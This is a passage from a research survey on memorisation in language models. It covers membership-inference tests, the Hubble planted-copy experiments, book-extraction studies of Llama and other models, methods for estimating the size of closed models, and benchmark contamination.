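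Short, formulaic posts from the question site StackExchange were easier to identify, and the test caught 52% of them with a threshold set for that site alone. Repeated exposure also made texts easier to identify. Among scientific papers, the test caught 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although each figure for repeated papers rests on only about 100 pairs.

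Collections are easier to detect because differences between individual documents average out, though differences between types of text remain. Papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This effect was larger than that of inserting a paper. When the team compared 13 of these uninserted papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

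### Sentences with verified counts

Most of these studies class each text as either present or absent. Nik Khah instead asked how many copies of a sentence the training data must contain before the model's loss shows that it was there. The study used infini-gram to count copies of sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels. It compared 162 of these sentences with 115 non-members. The non-members were 102 real sentences with one word changed, such as "house" to "cottage", and 13 unaltered sentences with a count of zero.

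The table shows how well loss separated the two groups in OLMo 2 1B.

| Copies of the members in OLMo 2's mix | AUC, all non-members | AUC, edited sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| All sentences from the novels | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Famous lines, median 1,192 | n/a | 0.83 |

Between 1 and 999 copies, more copies did not make a sentence easier to detect. The scores fell slightly as the number of copies rose, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The 13 sentences with a count of zero typically had a lower loss than the members. The books they come from were in the corpus, so the model may well have seen these sentences with different punctuation or line breaks.

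The edited sentences have a flaw of their own. Nik Khah compared 92 originals with their edits, and the original had the lower loss in at least 92% of pairs at every model size, typically by about 0.4 per token. If memory caused this gap, it should grow with the number of copies of the original in the training data. It did not grow in the 1B and 7B models. In the 13B model it rose from 0.332 to 0.568, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

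The simpler explanation is that the author's word suits the sentence better than the substitute. "Quite a week" is more natural than "rather a week", whether or not Jane Austen's work was in the training data. A test that picked the lower-loss sentence in each pair would be right over 90% of the time, but it would mostly measure word choice. The same flaw probably raises the AUC of 0.60, so the evidence of membership is even weaker than that score suggests.

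### The same sentence in two model families

To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah ran 747 sentences through both an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size. For each sentence, the study calculated

loss difference = OLMo 2's loss − Pythia's loss

count difference = log(copies in OLMo 2's mix + 1) − log(copies in the Pile + 1)

If exposure lowers loss, a sentence that is relatively more common in OLMo 2's data should have a relatively lower loss in OLMo 2, so the differences in frequency and loss should be negatively correlated.

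One family might also have lower loss on a particular author for reasons unrelated to copies, so the study compared each sentence only with others from the same book. The rank correlation between differences in count and differences in loss was −0.084 for the 7B pair and −0.065 for the 13B pair, where −1 is a perfect negative relationship. Chance would produce a correlation at least as strong about 1.6% of the time for the 7B pair and 6.7% for the 13B pair. Differences in count accounted for less than 1% of the variation in loss differences.

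Comparing sentences within a book may understate the effect of exposure. Most copies of a sentence from the middle of a novel come from complete copies of the book, so sentences from the same book should appear in the training data about equally often. Much of the variation in their counts may come from formatting differences that hide some copies from the search. The comparison removes differences in style between authors, but it also removes most of the real differences in exposure.

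Correlations across the six books were much stronger, at −0.94 and −0.49, but six books are too few to tell whether this reflects the number of copies or how easily each family handles each author.

### Famous lines

The score of 0.83 for famous lines comes from a very small sample. Nik Khah chose 12 lines, including openings of novels and a line from *Hamlet*. Two of the 12 edited versions turned out to be variants that people had really written, which left ten non-members. The 95% interval is 0.65 to 0.98.

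The score also depends on the comparison text. When the study compared the same 12 lines with newly written modern sentences, the AUC rose to 0.94.

These lines are famous in both corpora, so their high scores could reflect something other than the number of copies. However, the gap between the famous lines and their edits grew with model size, from 0.550 in the 1B model to 0.787 at 7B and 0.932 at 13B. This suggests memory, because larger models memorise more and the lines were equally famous in every case, but the evidence comes from only 12 lines.

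### Random insertion in Hubble

The Hubble models avoid the problem of fame, because Wei and colleagues chose at random how many copies of each text to include in the training data and used the texts left out as non-members. The table gives AUCs for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% that adjusts for how uncertain the model is at each position, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models.

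| Copies | Books, loss | Books, Min-K%++ | Biographies, loss | Biographies, Min-K%++ | MMLU, loss | MMLU, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

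The tests are close to chance when the training data contains one copy of the text, as they were in Banaei's study without a reference model. They are almost perfect when it contains 64 copies, although Nik Khah found almost no signal with several hundred.

Corpus size and model size explain much of this difference. OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4 trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble models. If memory depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, 64 copies in Hubble correspond to about 510 in OLMo 2. Wei and colleagues also found that smaller models need more copies, and OLMo 2 1B is much smaller than the 8B model in the table. We therefore expect it to need well over 500 copies for near-perfect detection, which fits Nik Khah's results.

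The length of the text matters too. Hubble's book passages had 1,000 characters, while Nik Khah's sentences had at most 16 words. In Banaei's study, the AUC for scientific papers rose from 0.587 when the test used the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when it used 4,096.

The one-word edits may also have hidden some memorisation, because a model that has memorised a sentence will also give a high probability to most of the edited version. Hubble's non-members share no such wording with its members.

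Nik Khah concludes that a model's loss on a text is either weak evidence that the text was in the training data or evidence that can't be separated from the effect of the text's fame. That conclusion applies to single sentences from well-known books, but Hubble shows that repeating a text in the training data can be enough to make it easy to detect.

### How much a match or a failure changes the odds

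Exact recall can also serve as a membership test. The OLMo 2 32B results on Wikipedia, where Cooper and colleagues compared training passages with later ones, show how much it can reveal. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (rate among members / rate among non-members)

The last column of the table assumes that the passage was equally likely to be a member or a non-member before the test.

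| Result | Rate among members | Rate among non-members | Odds multiplied by | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token match | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 | 94.9% |
| 10-token match | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 | 80.4% |
| No 10-token match | 92.46% | 98.16% | 0.94 | 48.5% |
| No 50-token match | 99.26% | 99.96% | 0.993 | 49.8% |

A 50-token match raises the probability that a passage was in the training data from 50% to about 95%. A failure to match lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points, because the model fails on more than 99% of passages whether or not it trained on them.

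The probability that a matching passage was in the training data still depends on what share of the tested passages were. If that share were only 1%, a 50-token match would raise a passage's probability from 1% to about 16%.

The figure of 18.5 is uncertain because it depends on a single matching control that was not a true non-member, so the actual figure is probably higher. However, even with no genuine matches in about 5,000 attempts, the match rate for non-members could be as high as 0.06%, at 95% confidence. A match would then multiply the odds of membership by about 12, raising even odds to a probability of 92%. The calculation applies only to text like these Wikipedia passages. A match on a software licence or a numbered list would be weaker evidence, because a model could more easily complete such text without having seen it.

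Testing more passages from the same document makes failure only slightly more informative. If a model failed on all 100 passages tested and the results were independent, the odds that the document was in the training data would fall by about half, for example from a probability of 50% to 33%. But a model that fails on one passage is more likely to fail on others from the same document, so the real drop would be smaller.

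A negative result is more useful for text that would appear many times in the corpus if it appeared at all. In Hubble's 8B model, passages with 64 copies in the training data almost always had a lower loss than passages with none. An ordinary loss on a passage would therefore be good evidence that the training data did not contain 64 copies of it, but would not rule out a single copy.

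## What can be inferred about models whose training data is undisclosed?

We can't infer from Pythia's results how much a closed-data model remembers, because the two differ in size, amount of training text and much else. Outsiders can still test a closed-data model directly, and such tests show that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised a few popular books almost completely and most books hardly at all. Outsiders can also roughly estimate a closed model's size from its recall, but two recent methods gave estimates for one OpenAI model that differ by a factor of 18.

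### What changes with a larger model

Llama 3.1 70B has about six times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model and was trained on about 50 times as much text. The extra parameters should strengthen recall, but the larger corpus should weaken it because each copy of a text makes up a smaller share of the training data.

The Hubble experiment gives a rough idea of the balance. Its 8B model began to reproduce Wikipedia passages exactly at about 16 copies in 100 billion tokens. For book passages, eight times as many parameters had about the same effect as four times as many copies. Suppose that this trade-off holds for larger models, and that only a text's frequency relative to the corpus matters. The number of copies needed for similar recall would then be

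copies ≈ 16 × (T / 100 billion) × (P / 8 billion)^(−2/3)

where T is the number of training tokens and P the number of parameters. For Llama 3.1 70B, with about 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 565 copies. A model with 405 billion parameters and the same training text would need about 175. The formula stretches two trends far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them, so these numbers could easily be wrong by a large factor. They do suggest that dilution outweighs size here, and that text with only a few copies is harder to recall in such models than in Hubble.

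Other differences complicate the comparison further.

| Difference from Pythia | Likely effect on recall | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Stronger | Open-data models of up to 32B parameters |
| Larger corpus | Weaker for a fixed number of copies | Planted texts in corpora of up to 500B tokens |
| More thorough deduplication | Weaker for repeated text | Mostly small models |
| Repeating high-quality sources | Stronger for those sources | Good evidence on repetition, but developers rarely say which sources they repeat |
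| Chat training | Less recitation in ordinary use, unknown effect on what the weights retain | Little direct evidence |
| Distillation (training on a larger model's output) | Unknown | Little direct evidence |

A developer can both deduplicate its training data and repeat some of the text, as OLMo 3's developers did. If a developer that doesn't disclose its data repeats novels because it considers them high-quality text, a novel could appear in training many more times than its number of copies on the web suggests, and outsiders would have no way to see this.

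Chat training could erase some memorised text from the model's weights, or it could only teach the model to respond differently to a prompt. In the second case, the weights still contain the text, and another prompt or further training might recover it. Researchers cannot easily tell which has happened by testing the finished chatbot.

### Two hundred books in fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures how much text from 200 books was memorised by 14 downloadable models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. Pythia and Llama were both trained on Books3, so the same book can be tested in an old, small model and a newer, larger one.

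The team took a 100-token window every ten characters through each book, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would generate the remaining 50 (the suffix) exactly. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix with a probability above a chosen threshold.

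The windows overlap so much that each character appears in roughly 20 suffixes, and it counts as covered if the model reproduces any one of them. Coverage therefore measures how much of a book someone could recover in pieces, using the right prefixes. It does not show that the model would reproduce the whole book in one go.

The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books.

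| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

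Testing only Pythia would have shown almost no difference between the two books and given no reason to expect that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of one of them. A larger model also does not always memorize more of a particular book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B covers about twice as much of *Sandman Slim* as Llama 3.1 70B does.

Average memorisation rates can hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. At the lowest probability threshold tested, 0.1%, its coverage was under 2% for most of the 200 books and above 10% for many others. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, including many popular ones, so the proportion of heavily memorised titles in this sample does not apply to Books3 as a whole.

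Model size explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 3.9% and 5.8%. Llama 3 models generally memorised more of a book than Llama 2 models of similar size, which in turn memorised more than Llama 1. Llama 3 was trained on about ten times as much text as Llama 1, so dilution should have weakened its memory of the books if the number of copies had stayed the same. Meta may have included more copies, made more passes over the books, or changed something else in training that mattered, but nobody outside Meta can tell which without the training data.

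Prompt length also matters. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Coverage of some other books improved little, so longer prompts don't reveal everything in the training data.

The researchers checked their method on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 could reproduce passages in only four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which appear all over the web. The researchers also tested Llama on books published after its training cutoff. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ except the copyright notice and popular quotations. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious, and the coverage figures almost certainly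 understate how much the models memorised.

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, starting from only its first few words. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that long passages of books have also been recovered from commercial chatbots.

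Cooper and colleagues argue that the variation between titles makes class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because these require authors to share a common injury, and a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's. The results differed even between books by Coates. Cooper and colleagues also argue that a model that has memorised much of a book could itself count as a copy or derivative work, although the courts had so far not accepted that argument.

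### Four books compared with later books by the same authors

A fixed threshold of 0.1% misses passages that a model has memorised but rarely produces. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper et al., July 2026) used matched controls to set a much lower threshold for each book. It paired four books from Books3 with books that the same authors published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. In two pairs, the books belonged to the same series and shared characters and plot elements.

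They scored every window in both books. The highest score in the later book, the control, showed how predictable that author's prose could be to a model that had never seen it, so they counted any window in the earlier book with a higher score as memorised. Before setting this threshold, they removed old text from the controls. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and leaving those lines in would have set the threshold far too high.

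| Book | Share memorised by Llama 3.1 70B | Share at least 100,000 times above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | A single window | n/a |

Each threshold depends on the most predictable passage in a single control book. Another book by the same author might have contained a more predictable one, and the method does not give a false-positive rate. The last column suggests that the choice of control book makes little difference for the first three books, since most of their memorised text would still exceed a threshold 100,000 times higher. Four books are too few to show how common such memorisation is.

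Most of this memorised text would never appear in practice. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% when up to five token edits per passage were allowed. A passage right at the threshold for this book would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take almost seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

The gap matters especially for commercial models. The researchers could measure tiny probabilities because anyone can download Llama and run it. Companies that offer a model only as an online service often return text without probabilities, so an outsider has to generate text and check it for memorised passages. If Llama 3.1 70B were available only this way, an outsider making 100,000 attempts per passage would miss more than four-fifths of the memorised text in *The Da Vinci Code*.

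### Estimating the size of closed models

Larger models recall more, so recall might reveal how large a closed model is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, uses obscure facts to estimate model size. The year a small university was founded can't be deduced, so a model must have stored it to recall it. If the plausible range is 500 years, the exact year carries about 9 bits of information. Earlier studies estimated that models store 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so this fact takes up the capacity of roughly three to five parameters.

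Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, of which 1,311 remained after checks for ambiguity. Many ask for founding years. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

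Each tenfold increase in model size raises accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Li inverts this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. Small errors in accuracy cause large errors in the estimate. An accuracy score five points too high doubles the estimated size, and one ten points too high multiplies it by 4.3.

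When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a band from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the calibration models have a trillion or more parameters, so estimates in that range rely heavily on extrapolation.

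The band does not include the uncertainty about how to score the answers, and that uncertainty turned out to be large. The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. It deducted a point for each wrong answer, so some small models scored below zero on the harder levels because they guessed often. The code raised those negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This flattened the line relating accuracy to model size, so a given gain in accuracy implied a much larger model.

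Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, removed this adjustment along with 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions. The estimates for the largest closed models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, though Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider the lower figure reliable either. Li replied that different reasonable settings put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion, and accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper dropped the penalty for wrong answers.

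A good fit to open models does not guarantee a good estimate for closed ones. Sturb and LawrenceC found a smaller penalty that fitted the open models better than Li's original choice, but they thought its estimates for closed models were too low.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measured how well models continue 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Nikolić gave each model between 4 and 24 words and asked for the next word, testing 100 random places in each text for each prompt length. Each prompt had five wordings, and Nikolić counted the answer as correct if the model gave the right word for at least one of them.

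This produced 444 accuracy figures for each model. Half were plain accuracy, and half were accuracy minus the model's average on four recent, little-known texts. A standard statistical method called principal component analysis combined them into a single number, *z*, chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. For 19 open models that use all their parameters on every token, the fitted relationship was

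parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

The fit had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two, so halving the estimate should give a lower bound. Nikolić also compared each closed model with open models of known size. If the closed model was significantly more accurate, it should be at least as large as the open model. The final figure is the higher of the two bounds.

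Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nikolić's lower bounds were below the true size for all 16 open models of this kind, though 16 successes out of 16 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 17%. Some bounds were far too low. The bound for MiMo v2 Pro, which has a trillion parameters, was 111 billion. Nikolić argues that the estimate for a mixture of experts can never exceed its total size, but the estimate for WizardLM-2 8x22B was 302 billion, and the model has 176 billion parameters. The bound was still valid only because it is half the estimate.

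### Why the two methods disagree

The table compares the estimates for four closed models. The fact-based figures for the two Claude models come from their reasoning modes, while Nikolić turned reasoning off.

| Model | From obscure facts (90% band) | From popular texts | Lower bound from popular texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6T (503B to 5.1T) | 866B | 433B |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766B (240B to 2.5T) | 563B | 405B |
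| GPT-5.4 | 1.1T (334B to 3.4T) | 163B | 111B |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T (677B to 6.9T) | 122B | 111B |

A lower bound of 111 billion is consistent with an estimate of 2.2 trillion, but the two methods disagree about which model is larger. The fact-based method puts GPT-4.1 at somewhat larger than Claude Opus 4.6, while the method based on popular texts puts it at about a seventh of the size.

The popular-text method usually underestimates the size of mixture-of-experts models, which could explain part of this discrepancy. Among the 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, the lowest estimate was 20% of the true size. If GPT-4.1 had 2.2 trillion parameters, its estimate would be under 6% of the true size. The two results are therefore consistent only if GPT-4.1's size is near or below the bottom of the fact-based range, or if something else lowered its score on popular texts.

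Both methods assume that closed models had about the same exposure to the test material as the open models used for calibration. This has some support from Li, who found that across 100 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models recalled obscure facts no better than older ones of the same size, to within the accuracy of the study. Sturb and LawrenceC found the same in every variation they tried. So average exposure does not seem to have changed much over time, at least among open models.

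Individual models can still differ a lot. The fact-based method overestimated the size of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.2. Its worst overestimate was 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B, which Nvidia made by further training Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1 70B also remembers far more of some books than other models of its size. Heavier exposure to the relevant text could explain both results. The developer of a closed model could make the same training choices, and the model would then look several times larger than it is.

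Nikolić argues that exposure should vary less between models for very famous texts, and tests this by ranking the 37 texts by how accurately each model continued them. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.906, but only 0.428 for the four little-known texts. However, a ranking shows only which texts are easier for a model, not how often the model trained on them. If one developer repeated every classic five times, its model could have the same ranking as the others and still score higher on every classic. Some texts are also easier to predict regardless of exposure, and a ranking of only four texts is very unstable.

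Refusals are another problem, especially for the fact-based method, which scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's line, that gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size. But on one of the harder levels, the share of questions refused rose from 15% for the older model to 85% for the newer one. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

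The same problem makes Claude Opus appear to shrink from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. The two methods give opposite results for Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. Between versions 3.5 and 4.5, the score on obscure facts fell by 7.2 points, while Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 billion to 49 billion parameters.

A model's score also depends on how well it retrieves facts as well as how many it stores, so the score can change without any change in the weights. Allowing DeepSeek V4 Pro to reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points, which corresponds to a 12-fold difference in size on Li's line, though the average gain over 30 models was only 2.3 points.

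Distillation could bias the estimates either way. Some obscure facts might appear more often in a larger model's answers than in ordinary web text, which would make a small model trained on those answers appear larger. If the answers were mostly worked solutions to maths and coding problems, they might contain fewer facts and make the small model appear smaller. A reader of the independent check suggested testing open models known to use distillation. Another replied that distillation cannot give a small model more capacity, so a distilled model should score no higher than a small model trained for a very long time. That is a reasonable upper limit, but most of the calibration models may be well below it. Neither method has been used to test the effect of distillation directly.

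*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports one possible sign of distillation, which is shared wrong answers. When two models from different companies both get an obscure question wrong, they hardly ever give the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share weights, gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched the wrong answers of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models 36% to 50% of the time, which could mean that it trained on text generated by several models. The counts are often small, so these matches justify further investigation but don't prove distillation.

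For now, these methods can suggest whether a closed model has closer to 50 billion or a trillion parameters, if the model refuses few questions. They cannot reliably rank the largest models or show that a new version is smaller than the last.

### What an outsider can claim

If a chatbot produces a long, hard-to-predict passage from a novel, and neither the prompt nor a web search supplied it, this is strong evidence that the model trained on that passage or a close variant. It does not show that the model trained on the whole novel. The seven largest models in the study of 200 books all remembered the same two parts of *Beloved*, and both contain quotations that appear widely online. To argue that a developer used the whole book, an outsider would need the model to produce passages from many parts of it that other sources rarely quote. Even then, the outsider could not tell from the wording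 which copy the developer used or how many times the model trained on it.

A correct answer to an obscure question is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which document the model learned from. The model could have learned the fact from any text that states it, including text written by another model, or it could have guessed. If a model can narrow a founding date to a 20-year period, it will get about one such question in 20 right by luck. A correct answer that includes several unrelated details is more convincing, which is why Li asked for a researcher's work as well as their field. Training text also covers some facts far more than others. Li found that models recognised researchers with a widely used piece of software or their own Wikipedia page much more often than others with similar numbers of citations. A model's failure to recognise someone is therefore weak evidence of how much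 of that person's work was in its training data.

A model's failure to reproduce a text is almost no evidence that the text was missing from its training data. The model may have trained on the text without memorising it, or may need a longer prompt to reproduce it, as with *Beloved*. A strict test can also miss near-copies, and a commercial chatbot may decline to continue a passage it has memorised.

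Failures can support a narrower claim about how often a particular prompt produces a passage. If *n* independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of success on each attempt is at most about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, that chance could still be as high as 0.3%, so a million identical requests could produce the passage about 3,000 times. The limit applies only to that prompt and that version of the model.

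## How far can memorised test questions distort a model's scores?

A model that has trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by remembering them. When researchers planted test questions in training data, a single copy of each question raised scores slightly, if at all. With 64 or more copies, a model could answer nearly all of the planted questions on some tests. The effect weakened as models trained on more fresh text.

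Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, inflates a score by

(share of questions contaminated) × (average gain in accuracy on those questions)

If 30% of the questions leaked and the model gains 20 percentage points on them, its overall score is 6 points too high. A developer can estimate the leaked share and the gain, but an outsider usually can't measure either when the training data isn't public.

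### How developers check

A developer can search the training data for each test question, then compare the model's accuracy on questions with and without a match. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and other developers adopted the method. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's check on Llama 3 suggested that contamination had raised its scores by up to 8 points on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, and 14 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. OpenAI reported that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results. Outsiders cannot repeat either check without the training text.

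*HRM-Text* (2026) looked for long runs of tokens shared between its training data and each test. The overlap may have slightly raised its 1B model's score on DROP, a reading test, but the model still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions that counted as clean.

This kind of comparison can mislead, because questions with a match may be easier or harder than the rest. For example, a textbook question that many websites repeat may be easy for most models even if they haven't memorised it.

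Outsiders have pooled what evidence they can find. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists 566 entries from 23 contributors and describes them as a small sample. Outsiders can also search the kind of public web text that developers probably use.

### Test questions in public corpora

Xu and colleagues used their infini-gram mini index to look for up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 tests. They took 50-character strings from each question, one starting at each word, and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the corpus. The table shows the percentage of dirty questions for some of the tests. Hubble's web pages came from DCLM-baseline, and the last two columns are separate crawls of the web from early 2025.

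| Test | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
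| BIG-bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate for SQuAD was 2.7% in one crawl and 33.0% in the other, so searching one corpus is weak evidence about a model trained on another. The figure for AIME 2024 represents only three of 30 questions.

Many of the matches include the answer. In DCLM-baseline, the question and answer appeared together in the test's own form for 82.6% of dirty questions, while 10.9% had no answer nearby. In the 2025-05 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. Some tests took their questions from the web, and blogs, papers and online quizzes reprint questions from others.

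The search misses reworded questions and shows only whether a question is present, not how many times it appears. Bordt and colleagues searched 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in a similar way and found that questions with high overlap usually matched fewer than ten times.

HellaSwag has no dirty questions in any of these corpora, yet Meta estimated a 14-point gain for Llama 3 on that test. Meta's training data may have contained the test, its method may have counted looser matches, or the matching questions may have been easier, but nobody outside Meta can tell which.

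### Planted questions in Hubble

Wei and colleagues chose at random how many copies of each test question to plant in Hubble's training data, so differences in difficulty do not confound the effect of repetition. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA rose after a single copy.

A follow-up study, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated, and compared the inflated score with that of the standard model, which had not trained on any of the planted questions. The middle columns of the table give the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. The last column gives that error divided by 0.3, which is an upper limit on the average gain per contaminated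 question.

| Test | Error, 1 copy | Error, 16 copies | Error, 64 or 256 copies | Largest possible gain per question, 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 80 |
| MMLU | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 44 |
| HellaSwag | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 19 |
| PIQA | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 18 |
| WinoGrande, fill in the blank | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 15 |
| WinoGrande, multiple choice | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 13 |

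The gain is largest where the model had the most room to improve. In a separate evaluation, the standard model scored about 54% on MMLU, so a model that gained 44 points would have answered almost every heavily repeated question correctly. The standard model could already answer most PIQA and HellaSwag questions, which left less room for improvement.

Most of the one-copy errors are too small to interpret. Two models trained on slightly different data will answer some questions differently by chance. If their answers differed at random on one contaminated question in ten, that alone would produce an error of about 0.8 points.

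The distortion also depends on how hard the leaked questions are, so it can differ greatly between two tests with the same share of leaked questions. With 64 or 256 copies, the error on MMLU was 0.5 points when the leaked questions were easy and 29.2 when they were hard. The highest possible error is 30, so the model must have gone from wrong to right on nearly every hard question.

### Whether the benefit spreads to other questions

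Training the Hubble models on some of a test's questions did little to improve their scores on the rest. They made small gains on unseen questions from PopQA and some versions of HellaSwag, did worse on those from WinoGrande, and did no better on those from the other planted tests.

In WinoGrande, a model has to decide which of two things a word in a sentence refers to. Each sentence has a twin with a small change that reverses the answer. For example, "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", but to the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Wei and colleagues planted only one sentence from each pair, and the models did worse on the twins of planted sentences than on completely unseen sentences, apparently because they had learned the answer without learning what made it right.

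The answers did not carry over to another format either. When the researchers planted questions as multiple choice and tested them as fill-in-the-blank sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions scored no better than chance on the originals. This is limited evidence that paraphrases don't inflate scores, because the models may have been too weak to use what they learned. They trained on only 100 billion tokens, and the ordinary 8B model of that kind scored 28% on MMLU in a general evaluation, where guessing gives 25%. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 2 13B gained more than 20 points after training on reworded test questions.

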